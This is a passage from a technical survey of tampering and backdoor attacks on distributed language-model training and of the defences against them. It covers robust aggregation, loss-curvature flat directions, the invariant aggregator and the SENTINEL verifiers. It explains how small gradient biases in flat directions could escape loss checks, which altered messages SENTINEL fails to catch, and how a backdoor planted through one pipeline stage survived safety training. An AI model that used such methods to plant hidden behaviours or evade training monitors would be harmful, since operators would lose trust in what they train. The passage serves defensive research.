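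*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) makes the same objection and offers a related method that adjusts the threshold as it runs. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) proposes a variant, the centered truncated mean, and proves it robust if the reference point and radius fit the honest gradients well enough. This condition is clearer, but the server still needs a good reference point and radius.

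Malinovsky and colleagues extend worker momentum to Muon and show that momentum reduces random differences between honest workers but not persistent ones. If one site trains mostly on code and another on news, their average gradients differ at every step, and the difference accumulates as a malicious bias would.

In their tests on CIFAR-10, they combined worker momentum with a version of the geometric median, and eight of the 25 workers were bad. Under one attack, accuracy was 90.1% when the workers had similar mixtures of images and 69.1% when the mixtures differed greatly. With equally different mixtures but no attack, accuracy was 88.0%, so the differences lowered accuracy mostly by making the attack harder to resist. Large pretraining runs can mostly avoid this problem by shuffling the text before dividing it among workers.

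Behfar and Mortier try to detect tampering without keeping records of each participant. Their system trains several copies of a model on different random groups of participants and treats growing disagreement between the copies as a warning. In simulations with 100 participants fine-tuning a small language model, it detected backdoor attempts better than two earlier kinds of detector.

Slow drift remained the hardest attack to detect. Its AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked case as more suspicious than an honest one, was mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One possible reason is that the results cover only about 20 rounds, which leaves little time for a small bias to add up. Behfar and Mortier's theory suggests another. A bias drives the copies apart, but bad participants who send unusually similar updates also reduce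 the random variation between the copies.

### What changes on a shared link and in a real optimizer

Both defences assume many workers, most of them honest. Two linked sites have no majority, but the accumulated difference between their totals could still show that something is wrong. In the earlier two-site example, honest totals typically differ by the length of the full gradient, G, so an error of 5% of that length barely changes the difference in one step.

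If each site kept a running sum of the differences between its own total and the one it received, the error would match the accumulated noise after 400 steps and be five times as large as the noise after 10,000. This check would work only if both sites trained on the same mixture of text, and it would not show whether the fault was in the link or at the other site. It would also miss changes that vary in direction and cancel in the sum. Such changes would not build up steadily, but they could still have a lasting effect because a model does not respond linearly to its gradients.

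The optimizer also affects which biases matter. The proofs for centered clipping and the filter cover updates proportional to the gradient, not AdamW's rescaled steps. With AdamW, if a weight's gradients are mostly noise, a bias of 0.05 standard deviations moves the weight by about 0.05 times the learning rate per step. Over 10,000 steps, the bias moves the weight by about 500 times the learning rate, while the noise moves it by about 100 times the learning rate. These distances are the same whether the weight's gradients are large or tiny.

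A comparison of whole gradients depends mostly on the weights with the largest gradients, so it could miss a bias in the other weights that moves them just as far. A defender would do better to rescale the differences as AdamW does before comparing them.

Malinovsky and colleagues tested AdamW on the server after robust aggregation of worker momentum, with 20 honest workers and five bad ones. Strongly reversed gradients lowered the accuracy of a small image model from 64.7% to 21.5%. With Muon, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 31.7%. These attacks were far cruder than a small repeated bias, so the results are weak evidence about slow changes, but they show that combining robust aggregation with these optimizers does not protect against attacks in general.

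The linear sum also leaves out the honest gradients, which push a weight back once a bias has moved it away from its best value. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ, a constant bias b in the averaged gradient moves the weight a distance of b/μ, where the honest gradient cancels the bias. The weight then stops moving, and the loss is higher by b²/(2μ). If the attack ends, honest gradients return the weight to its best value.

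Evidence against a bad worker can keep growing after the damage has levelled off, because the worker's record continues to drift even once the weight has stopped moving. The loss pushes every worker's gradient equally, so its effect cancels when the defender compares them, but the bad worker's bias remains.

How far the weight moves before it stops depends on the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01, a bias of 0.05 in the averaged gradient and a curvature of 1, the weight settles 0.05 from its best value within a few hundred steps, and the loss rises by 0.00125. If the curvature is 0.0001 instead, the untampered gradients barely pull the weight back, and after 10,000 steps it has moved by about 5, which is a hundred times as far, with almost exactly the same rise in loss.

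## Can weights change without changing the training loss?

Weights can move far with almost no effect on the training loss if they move in directions where the loss is nearly flat, as the low-curvature weight did in the last example. Large models have many such directions. But the training loss is an average over the training data, so a direction that is flat for ordinary text can still be steep for a rare input.

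### Slope and curvature

Suppose that training has reached the weights w, and something moves them by a small displacement d. The loss is then approximately

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of curvatures. The entry in row i and column j is how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j rises slightly. For 340 billion weights the table would have about 10²³ entries, so nobody computes it in full. But researchers can multiply it by a chosen direction using about as much compute as two gradients, and repeated multiplications reveal its main features.

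The Hessian has directions, called eigenvectors, whose effects on the last term add up. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue λ, the curvature in that direction, and the list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. If dᵢ is the displacement along eigenvector i, the last term equals ½ Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ².

Where the slope is zero, only this term remains. Moving the weights by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5. With curvature 0.01, the same move raises it by 0.00005. The largest K2-Horizon model's loss typically fluctuated by 0.012, so the first increase would be obvious, but the second is about 1/240 the size of the fluctuation.

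Low curvature also makes a displacement last longer. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.01λ, where λ is the curvature in the direction of the displacement. The displacement disappears in one step if the curvature is 100, but takes about 6,900 steps to halve if it is 0.01.

During training the slope is rarely zero, and even a gentle slope can matter more than the curvature. If the slope in the flat direction is 0.01, a displacement of 0.1 changes the loss by 0.001, which is 20 times the curvature term. A displacement therefore barely affects the loss only if both the slope and the curvature in its direction are small. The slope term is zero for a displacement at right angles to the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, a gradient error at right angles to the true gradient causes such a displacement and barely changes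 the gradient norm.

### Spectra of language models

In small image classifiers, the Hessian usually has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes, and the rest are close to zero. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements for a language model in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, using a model with 168 million weights trained on 3 billion tokens. For each spectrum, they multiplied the Hessian by a series of 1,200 directions to resolve eigenvalues up to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.

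At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum had a distinct group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Most of them came from the last layer, which scores every possible next token. After this group, the eigenvalues declined as a power law, in which the eigenvalue of rank i is proportional to

i^(−α).

The exponent α was about 0.65 for the Hessian. At that rate, the eigenvalue ranked 10 millionth is about a twentieth the size of the one ranked 100,000th. For the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian that cannot have negative eigenvalues, α was about 0.96.

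The decline is gradual, so there is no natural boundary between steep and flat directions. The tail looked much the same at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling. It was also spread across layer types roughly in proportion to their number of weights, so an operator could not monitor the flat directions by watching only one type of layer.

Some eigenvalues were negative. Where the slope is zero, moving either way along such a direction lowers the loss, so checking for a rise in loss would miss the change. After Adam's rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at the medium batch size and much larger at the largest. Meterez and colleagues suspect that parts of the network that are almost never active cause this, because Adam's rescaling magnifies the curvature of weights whose recent gradients are close to zero. Whether a direction counts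 as flat depends partly on how the optimizer scales the weights.

Estimates for larger models are much rougher. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open model with 120 billion weights and found very large negative eigenvalues. They used only 10 multiplications and sequences of 64 tokens from Wikipedia articles, and they skipped a correction for accumulated rounding errors. They did not know what data OpenAI trained it on, and they call the result "only indicative". Under the rule of thumb that Meterez and colleagues use, 10 multiplications resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest, so the estimate gives some information about the steepest directions but almost none about the flat ones.

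### Does learning happen in the steep or the flat directions?

If training hardly used the flat directions, an operator could treat any movement along them as suspicious. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, gave some evidence that training makes little use of them. They trained small image classifiers and found that, soon after the start, nearly all of the gradient lay in the few steepest directions, one for each class. A small gradient descent step lowers the loss in proportion to the gradient's squared length, so a step that kept only the steep part should work almost as well as the full step. They suggested that learning might happen mostly in those steep directions.

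Later experiments contradicted this. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, trained small networks normally, then kept only the steep part of every update from step 30 onwards. Progress stopped at around step 50. When they removed the steep part instead, the loss kept falling and usually ended lower than in normal training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, found the same contrast in a sentence classifier with 2 million weights. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, found it with four workers that trained separately for five steps at a time and then averaged their weights.

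A model with two weights shows how both findings can be true. Let the curvatures be 100 and 0.01 and the best value of each weight be 0, and suppose the weights are now at 0.01 and 10:

| | Steep weight | Flat weight |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 100 | 0.01 |
| Distance from best value | 0.01 | 10 |
| Gradient | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Loss still to remove | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The steep weight supplies 99% of the squared gradient norm, but the flat weight accounts for 99% of the remaining loss. Correcting the steep weight lowers the loss by at most 0.005, and noise from the next batch soon pushes it away again. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) cites evidence that noise plays this role, since the gradient's tendency to point in steep directions seems to disappear as the batch grows.

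In the same example, an attacker could reverse the flat part of the gradient, from (1.0, 0.1) to (1.0, −0.1), without changing the norm, but the flat weight would move away from its best value. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss after one step would be only 0.0002 higher than in normal training. After 1,000 steps of this reversal, it would be about 0.2 higher, and an operator would see that learning had failed. Small changes in flat directions can therefore go unnoticed for a while, but the loss will eventually show them if they keep undoing useful learning.

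The steep directions still matter for stability. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the steep part of each update, the loss spiked more often and training was no faster. Enlarging the flat part made training faster. Zakarin and Singh found that training without the steep part could become unstable, with the largest curvatures and the gradient norm growing. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* likewise treats the steep directions as important for how the curvature changes, but not as where most of the decrease in loss happens.

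The direct removal tests used small networks. Zhou and colleagues roughly halved the training time of language models with 72 and 134 million weights by treating the two parts differently, but they estimated the steep directions from past updates instead of measuring the Hessian. Their result fits the later view but is less direct evidence for it.

### Two meanings of "flat"

In Belrose and Scherlis's experiments, networks could not learn in the flat part. This seems to conflict with the removal experiments, but the two sets of experiments define the flat part differently. In the removal experiments, it is everything outside the few steepest directions, including directions of moderate or even strongly negative curvature.

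Belrose and Scherlis instead studied how training affects a small change in the starting weights. Training enlarges the change in some directions, shrinks it in others, and preserves it almost exactly in the rest, which they call the bulk. Their main network had 4,810 weights and recognised the ten handwritten digits. The definition used in the removal experiments would count 4,800 of its directions as flat, while the bulk contained about 3,000. Training made no progress when confined to the bulk, but worked about as well as normal when confined to the other directions.

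The results are therefore compatible. Much of learning happens outside the steepest few directions, but a large group of directions may still play almost no part in it. An operator can't block all movement outside the steepest directions without also blocking learning. Movement in this narrower bulk would be more suspicious, but finding the bulk required differentiating through the entire training run, which is practical only for tiny networks.

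### Flat on average but steep for rare inputs

The Hessian of the training loss is the average of the Hessians for each training sequence, so a rare input has as little weight in the curvature as in the loss. Suppose one sequence in a million has a curvature of 1,000 in some direction and the rest have zero. The average curvature is then 0.001. Moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 5 on the rare sequence, but by only 0.000005 on average.

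This makes concealment possible in principle, and there is experimental evidence that flat directions in a language model hold specific behaviours. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied text that a 7-billion-weight model had memorised word for word. Earlier work had found that the loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved. But each passage has its own direction of sharp curvature, so these directions look flat when averaged over many passages, while mechanisms that many inputs share stay sharply curved.

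The team estimated the average curvature of weight matrices in three layers and removed the flattest components. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
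| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. For the chief executives of companies, it fell by 78% relative to the original model, while for the most common kinds of fact it changed by a few points or not at all. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

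However, the edit raised perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, from 19.0 to 22.8 on general text. This means the loss rose by 0.18, about 15 times K2-Horizon's typical fluctuation. The edit removed a large part of several matrices. A smaller change aimed at one behaviour might raise the loss much less, but Merullo and colleagues did not test that. They also removed behaviours the model had learned in training, which is a different task from adding a new one through altered gradients.

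Their curvature estimate treats each weight matrix separately, which can make it badly wrong. When Granziol and Juarev ignored the interactions between layers in a model with 0.6 billion weights, the error in the Hessian's effect on a random direction was nearly as large as the effect itself. The edit changed the model's behaviour whether or not the estimate is accurate, but that doesn't show that the removed components were the flattest directions of the whole model.

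Belrose and Scherlis give a second example at a much smaller scale. Changing their digit network's weights along the bulk had almost no effect on its predictions for ordinary test images, but it altered the predictions for random noise about as much as changes in other directions did. An operator who tested only ordinary digits would have missed the effect on noise. However, the altered predictions weren't designed to achieve anything specific, whereas a backdoor has to produce a chosen response to a chosen trigger.

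### What stands in the way of a hidden change

An attacker would need to move the weights in a direction that is flat for ordinary data, meaning the loss barely changes, but that has the desired effect when the trigger is present. Most flat directions probably have no effect useful to an attacker. That would fit the mostly harmless weight drift that Ma and colleagues saw on faulty machines, although they did not measure curvature.

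The loss surface also changes during training. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the group of ten steepest directions stayed much the same over long periods, but the next ten changed quickly. Meterez and colleagues tested how long a fixed slope and curvature could predict the rest of a run. At the medium batch size, predictions made in the first half of training stayed accurate for at most 0.3% of the run, and those made at the 90% point stayed accurate for 8.4%. A direction that is flat early in training may therefore not stay flat for long, but there is more time to exploit one late in training.

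Later learning may also undo the change, since ordinary updates keep moving the weights in many flat directions. The bulk in Belrose and Scherlis's network is a worrying exception, because changes there survived all of training and affected only unusual inputs. Nobody has shown that large language models have a comparable bulk.

Measuring a detailed spectrum also takes a lot of memory. For the 168-million-weight model, each spectrum required about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs, and 10 million tokens of text. The same method would need about 1,600 terabytes for a model with 340 billion weights. The method also requires the model's weights and suitable data. An in-transit attacker on the link in NVIDIA's design sees neither, while a compromised worker has at least some of both.

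An attacker can find much of the steep part without calculating the Hessian, by comparing workers' weights. Dimlioglu and colleagues found that when workers train separately between exchanges, their weights drift apart mostly in the steep directions. Whatever lies outside the steep part is flat in the broader sense. The test networks had only two or ten steep directions, and the team used up to 48 recorded differences between workers to find them. Finding thousands of steep directions in a language model would take thousands of recorded differences, and two sites provide only one per exchange. Operators could use the same method to monitor the flat part of the updates.

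An attacker may not need to know the curvature. Baruch and colleagues backdoored small image classifiers without measuring a Hessian. The computation needed to find flat directions is therefore a poor reason to feel safe, at least from compromised workers.

### A defence that compares signs

Flat directions also make it easier for a few workers to control the average gradient. Suppose 16 honest workers and four bad ones send gradients for a weight. If the honest gradients average 1.0, each bad worker has to send a value below −4 to reverse the sign of the average. If they average 0.01, any value below −0.04 is enough, and a value that small is hard to notice.

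Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, designed a defence against this weakness. They define a flat region by its small slope, not its curvature, because the size of the honest gradients determines how easily a bad worker can outweigh them. For each weight, the server does the following:

1. It counts each worker's value as +1 or −1 according to its sign, and averages these signs.
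2. If the average is too close to zero, the workers disagree about the direction, and the server leaves the weight unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, as in the trimmed mean.

Suppose the correct gradient is slightly positive, but noise makes seven of the 16 honest values negative. The four bad workers also send negative values, so nine values are positive and 11 are negative. The median would be negative, as the bad workers intended. The average sign is only −0.1, so a server with a threshold such as 0.5 would not move the weight. If all 16 honest workers sent positive values, the average sign would be 0.6 and the server would move the weight. The trimming step would then remove the four bad values, however large they were.

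Wang and colleagues prove that the rule is less likely than the trimmed mean to take a step in the attacker's direction, and no less likely to take a correct one. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the workers are bad and that the attacker's preferred weights lie outside the region spanned by the honest workers' best weights. It does not cover backdoors inside that region, which may well exist in a model with many flat directions.

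The tests used federated learning with 100 participants, of whom 15 or 20 took part in each round. The attacker controlled 10% of the participants in a task on the sentiment of Twitter posts and 20% in the other two tasks, CIFAR-10 and the detection of phishing emails. The backdoor responded to inputs that were very unlikely to occur in the honest participants' data. "Backdoor" in the table means the share of trigger inputs that received the attacker's answer:

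| Aggregation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 backdoor | Twitter accuracy | Twitter backdoor | Phishing backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.8% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain average | 67.9% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 44.0% | 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 68.7% | 51.2% | 72.8% | 64.0% | 99.9% |
| Norm limit with added noise | 45.4% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 37.4% | 99.9% |
| Majority sign | 30.1% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 66.7% |
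| Invariant aggregator | 67.7% | 0.1% | 68.7% | 29.6% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary emails was 99.9% in every case. The norm limit with added noise, which Sun and colleagues had found promising on handwritten digits, did badly here. The invariant aggregator stopped the backdoor almost completely in two of the tasks, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On Twitter posts, the task closest to language modelling, the backdoor's success rate was still three times what it was without an attack, and ordinary accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with plain averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants' texts have fewer features in common than images do, because the sentiment of a post depends on the whole sentence.

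The rule would be harder to apply in a large language model. In the earlier example with 128 workers, each worker's gradient was mostly noise. If the noise and the full gradient are spread evenly over the weights, only about 73 of the 128 workers would send the correct sign for a typical weight, giving an average sign of 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 would stop almost all learning. If 13 bad workers always sent the wrong sign, there would be about 66 correct signs and 62 wrong ones, which is hardly enough of a difference to identify the right direction.

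Worker momentum could help by reducing the noise before the server compares signs. With a momentum coefficient of 0.99, about 99% of the honest signs would be correct, provided the full gradient stayed steady for a few hundred steps. Comparing signs offers much less protection when there are only two sites. The server could refuse to move a weight when their signs differ, but it couldn't also discard the highest and lowest values, because none would be left to average. An attacker could therefore send an extreme value with the correct sign and pass the check.

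## What have experiments on language models shown?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted small image classifiers. The two most detailed studies on language models, both from 2026, concern pipeline training, in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers. One study put a backdoor into a model while barely changing the loss on ordinary text. The other tested a defence against sabotage and found that the attacks the defence missed raised the loss far less than most of those it caught.

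### How pipeline training works

Suppose four workers split a 16-layer model. The first passes the text through layers 1 to 4 and sends the results, called activations, to the second. The second applies layers 5 to 8, and so on until the last worker computes the loss. In the backward pass, each worker sends the one before it an activation gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each activation rose slightly. The receiving worker uses it to compute the gradient for its own weights and the activation gradient to send further back.

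Each worker's group of layers is called a stage. Larger runs have several copies of the pipeline, and the copies of each stage average their weight gradients, as in data parallelism.

An altered activation passes through every later stage and can change the loss at the same step, while an altered activation gradient reaches only earlier stages and affects the loss only at later steps, through the weights. A worker also has more influence over its own stage than over a whole model. In a grid of 16 stages with eight workers each, one worker is less than 1% of the total but supplies an eighth of its stage's average gradient.

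### A backdoor from one compromised stage

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on conversations about finance. They split the model into four stages and gave the attacker the second, so the attacker saw neither the input text nor the model's answers. The attacker knew the original model and which layers were in its own stage. It changed those layers' weights during training, aiming to make the finished model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present.

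When the attacker made the change gradually, the validation loss (the loss on held-out text) was almost the same as in a clean run. With the trigger, the share of answers that an automated classifier rated as safe fell from 80% to 6%. Fine-tuning without an attack also left about 20% of answers unsafe.

The team then gave the finished models further safety training. The trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests if the attacker had made the change gradually, but safety training erased a change made all at once at the start. The gradual version was the best of several the team tried, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards it.

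This is direct evidence that a language model can acquire a harmful hidden behaviour while its validation loss looks normal. The result fits the earlier arithmetic, since finance conversations would rarely, if ever, contain both the trigger and a harmful request.

The experiment by Ersoy and colleagues is weaker evidence about tampered gradients, because the attacker changed weights directly and correctly computed every message it sent from the changed weights. They did not report the gradient norm, so it is unknown whether it would have looked normal. They tested no defences, leaving those to future work. They also did not test pretraining, a large model, or an attacker who could only alter messages in transit.

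The set-up also had only one worker per stage. If honest workers had held copies of the same layers, their weights would have differed from the attacker's, and comparing them could have exposed the change. A proof that each new set of weights follows correctly from the last would address the problem even without copies.

### How SENTINEL checks messages between stages

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. All activations and activation gradients pass through the verifiers, which compare each message with a running average of earlier ones. They don't repeat the workers' calculations because, although this would catch every attack, it would halve the training speed.

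The verifiers update this average as momentum does, using the mean of the workers' current messages. In the main tests, they kept a share of 0.9 of the old average for activations and 0.8 for activation gradients. Almost 90% of the average therefore came from the last 20 steps for activations and the last 10 for activation gradients. The verifier measures how far each worker's message is from this average in four ways:

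- **Mean absolute difference:** the average size of the difference between corresponding values.
- **Normalized Euclidean distance:** the average squared difference after rescaling both vectors to the same mean and spread. It ignores a change in overall size.
- **Sign flip ratio:** the share of values whose sign differs from that of the running average.
- **Sliced Wasserstein distance:** the difference between the two distributions of values, measured along random directions.

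The limits adapt to the run. For each measure, the verifier keeps a history of accepted distances and finds the median q₂ and the quartiles q₁ and q₃, which enclose the middle half. It flags a message at distance Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁).

If the quartiles are 0.48 and 0.53, the median is 0.50 and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.425 and 0.575. It raises or lowers k to keep the false alarm rate near a target.

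A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. When a verifier flags a message, verifiers further along the pipeline ignore the errors that message causes, so they don't flag honest workers. The system also replaces the affected activation gradients with their running average. If more than half of a stage's workers look abnormal at once, the verifier treats this as a change in training itself and clears the flags.

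This design is better suited to detecting sudden changes than slow ones. The verifier counts violations but doesn't add up small deviations, so a constant bias within the limits never counts against a worker. Accepted messages also enter the history that sets later limits, so the limits could follow a slow drift.

### Which attacks it caught

The main tests trained eight copies of a model with 0.6 billion weights, each split into 16 stages, for a total of 128 workers. A quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at a time. The workers running the first layer and the last two were always honest. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, or about 0.5 billion tokens, and the first 1,000 steps had no attackers so the verifiers could learn what was normal.

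The table shows results on C4, a collection of web text. The F1 score combines the share of flagged workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that were flagged. A score of 100% means the system flagged every malicious worker and no others. Without an attack, the validation loss was 3.82.

| Change to the messages | F1, activations | Loss with checks / without | F1, activation gradients | Loss with checks / without |
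|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant values | 100% | 3.81–3.82 / 7.78–11.76 | 94–100% | 3.82–3.83 / 3.94–10.63 |
| Random values | 100% | 3.83 / 7.78 | 100% | 3.82 / 9.60 |
| All signs reversed | 100% | 3.82 / 4.11 | 0% | 3.89 / 3.89 |
| Some signs flipped | 94–100% | 3.82–3.84 / 4.57–4.67 | 0% | 3.94–3.99 / 3.93–3.99 |
| Outdated values | 94% | 3.84 / 7.68 | 100% | 3.83 / 10.16 |
| Added noise | 88% | 3.83 / 3.89 | 100% | 3.83 / 10.81 |
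| Noise within the usual range | 100% | 3.82–3.84 / 7.68 | 86–88% | 3.94–3.97 / 4.17–4.22 |

The verifiers caught most attacks within about 15 steps and kept the loss close to normal, but they missed every worker that reversed activation gradients or flipped some of their signs. This is probably because activation gradients depend heavily on the text in the batch, so their running average is close to zero, and a reversed gradient is about as far from that average as the correct one. Activations have more stable typical values, so a reversal would be easy to see.

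A norm check on those messages would have missed the same attacks, because changing signs doesn't change a vector's length. Flipping every sign in a message also reverses the weight gradients it produces in earlier stages, and their length stays the same too. In the earlier example where noise made up three quarters of the squared norm, reversing one of eight workers' gradients would lower the norm of the averaged gradient only from 2.0 to about 1.9.

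In further tests, when the verifiers compared messages with the current average instead of a running one, only 23% of the workers they accused were malicious, and the loss rose to 6.25 under an attack with outdated activations. No single distance measure did as well as all four together. The system also became less precise when more than about 60% of the malicious workers attacked at once.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and kept their own running averages. The verifiers caught every such worker. But this attack was still crude, since it raised the loss to about 7.78 when there were no verifiers. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether verifiers would catch an attacker who aimed for a much smaller effect.

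### Results at larger scale

Detection was less reliable in some of the larger tests. In a run with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, the system caught 69% of the malicious workers under a mixture of activation attacks, for an F1 score of 80%. The validation loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. With 1.2 billion weights, the system missed every worker that added noise to activations. In an attack that used outdated activations, it caught all the malicious workers, but most of the workers it flagged were honest.

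The run with the most workers used 256 to train a model with 0.6 billion weights, and its F1 score for detecting added noise was 41%. The team did little tuning for these larger set-ups, so better settings might improve the results. But an operator would have to choose settings for a new run without knowing which attacks to expect.

Most of these workers were simulated on one to three machines with eight GPUs each. In a more realistic test, the team used 128 cloud machines and a system called SWARM, which sends each batch to whichever workers are available. Mixed attacks seriously disrupted training when there was no verification, but training with SENTINEL continued normally.

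None of these tests covers the main exchange of weight gradients between data-parallel workers, which the team assumed to be honest. Training still worked when they replaced the plain average in that exchange with Krum or Bulyan, but no worker attacked the exchange. SENTINEL also only partly protects against an attacker who alters messages in transit. A message altered on its way to a verifier looks like one from a bad worker, but nothing checks the message again after it leaves the verifier.

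### How much harm did the missed attacks do?

Across more than 75 attack set-ups, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that verifiers usually caught the attacks that raised validation loss the most, and that the attacks they missed raised it less. This is reassuring about sabotage. Without checks, some attacks left the model with a loss above 10, close to random guessing. The attacks that the verifiers missed entirely in the C4 tests raised the loss by only 0.07 to 0.17.

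On another dataset, OpenWebText, the largest rise in loss from a mostly undetected attack was 0.22, which increases perplexity by about 24%. When the team repeated two tests with different random starting points, the loss had a standard deviation of at most 0.008, so a rise of 0.22 would be obvious next to a comparable clean run.

The verifiers caught 75–79% of the workers whose altered activation gradients stayed within the usual range, but took 100 to 230 steps on average to ban them. The final loss with these altered gradients was still higher than under full reversal, which the verifiers never caught.

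The finding is much weaker evidence about behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. All the attacks aimed to disrupt training, and the team lists backdoors as a separate threat outside the study. Damage in this comparison means a higher average loss on ordinary text, so a successful backdoor that left ordinary predictions unchanged would count as harmless, as the change in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment would have.

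In the main set-up, each validation also used only about 1,280 pieces of text, so a rare trigger would seldom appear in one.

Inserting a backdoor might still disturb the messages enough for a verifier to detect it. Nobody has tested SENTINEL on such a case, and Ersoy and colleagues' set-up had no honest copies of the attacked stage for SENTINEL to compare it with.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

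SENTINEL comes with a theorem that limits how much undetected workers can disturb training. If L₀ is the starting loss, L* is a lower limit on the loss and T is the number of steps, the average expected squared norm of the full gradient is at most

(L₀ − L*)/(αT) + (Cζ² + Dσ²)/α.

Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradient noise, ζ is the largest gradient error from undetected workers, and α, C and D depend on the training settings. Only the first term shrinks as training continues, so training ends up near a point where the gradient is zero, and a larger undetected error can leave it further from that point.

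The proof sets ζ in proportion to the verifier's threshold, so a stricter threshold should mean less damage. But the proof shows only that a small enough change to a message will go undetected, and then assumes that every undetected change must be small. The reversed gradients are a counterexample. If the running average is (0, 0), the correct gradient (1.2, 1.6) and its reverse (−1.2, −1.6) are both at distance 2.0 from it, but they are 4.0 apart. Because their distances from the average are equal, even a stricter threshold can't distinguish them.

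A weaker limit does hold for an ordinary distance, such as the mean absolute difference. The error can't exceed the sum of the correct and altered messages' distances from the average. But this limit depends on how much honest messages vary, so a stricter threshold can't reduce it to zero. The proof also assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler optimizer than the AdamW used in the tests. The measured losses are better evidence of limited damage than the theorem is.

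A second result is a formula for how many bad workers a run can tolerate while still meeting the assumption that most workers at every stage are honest. It applies to runs that assign workers to stages at random. With 16 stages of eight workers, the formula can't guarantee an honest majority at every stage with 95% probability, even if only one worker is bad. With 16 workers per stage, it allows 19 bad workers out of 256. The formula is conservative, so the real limits are probably higher.

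### Other tests on language models

Some experiments gave every worker a complete copy of the model. In Malinovsky and colleagues' tests on children's stories, robust aggregation kept the damage to ordinary predictions fairly small. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) trained a much smaller model, with about 0.4 million weights, to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Three of the 20 workers were malicious. Perplexity fell from above 60 to between 10 and 12 with every method tested, so the model still learned. But results from such a weak model are limited evidence about subtle damage to a strong one.

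In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The workers shared written answers instead of gradients, and each trained its own model on all the answers. A quarter of the answers came from an attacker. With models of 1.5 billion weights, up to 100% of the answers from the honest workers' models showed the attacker's chosen behaviour within 50 training rounds. The attacker's answers still earned high rewards, because the reward depended on the format and the final result.

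Two defences worked against some of these attacks. One checked whether the shared model could plausibly have written each token. The other used a separate language model to judge the answers, but it also rejected about a quarter of good honest ones. Neither stopped an attack that made answers needlessly long. The workers in this experiment computed correct gradients from bad text, so the results are stronger evidence about the limits of a single summary score than about altered gradients.

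Research on federated fine-tuning adds two other kinds of attacker. One is a malicious server that combines the participants' updates. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), such a server planted advertisements in a question-answering model while largely preserving the quality of ordinary answers. A few further training steps on harmless data gradually weakened the backdoor, so a hidden behaviour doesn't always persist. The server saw updates but no training text, like an attacker on a link between sites. It had much more power than such an attacker, though, because it also controlled the final model.

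*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that the greater danger may be untrusted data spread among honest participants. Comparing participants would then be less useful, because no small group would stand out. *FedGraph* (October 2026), which proposes a defence for federated fine-tuning, still describes the effect of backdoors in this setting as underexplored.

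### What a large open run watches

The largest run with untrusted participants was real training, in which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) pretrained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Participants trained alone for 30 steps at a time, as in DiLoCo, and then sent a heavily compressed record of how their weights had changed.

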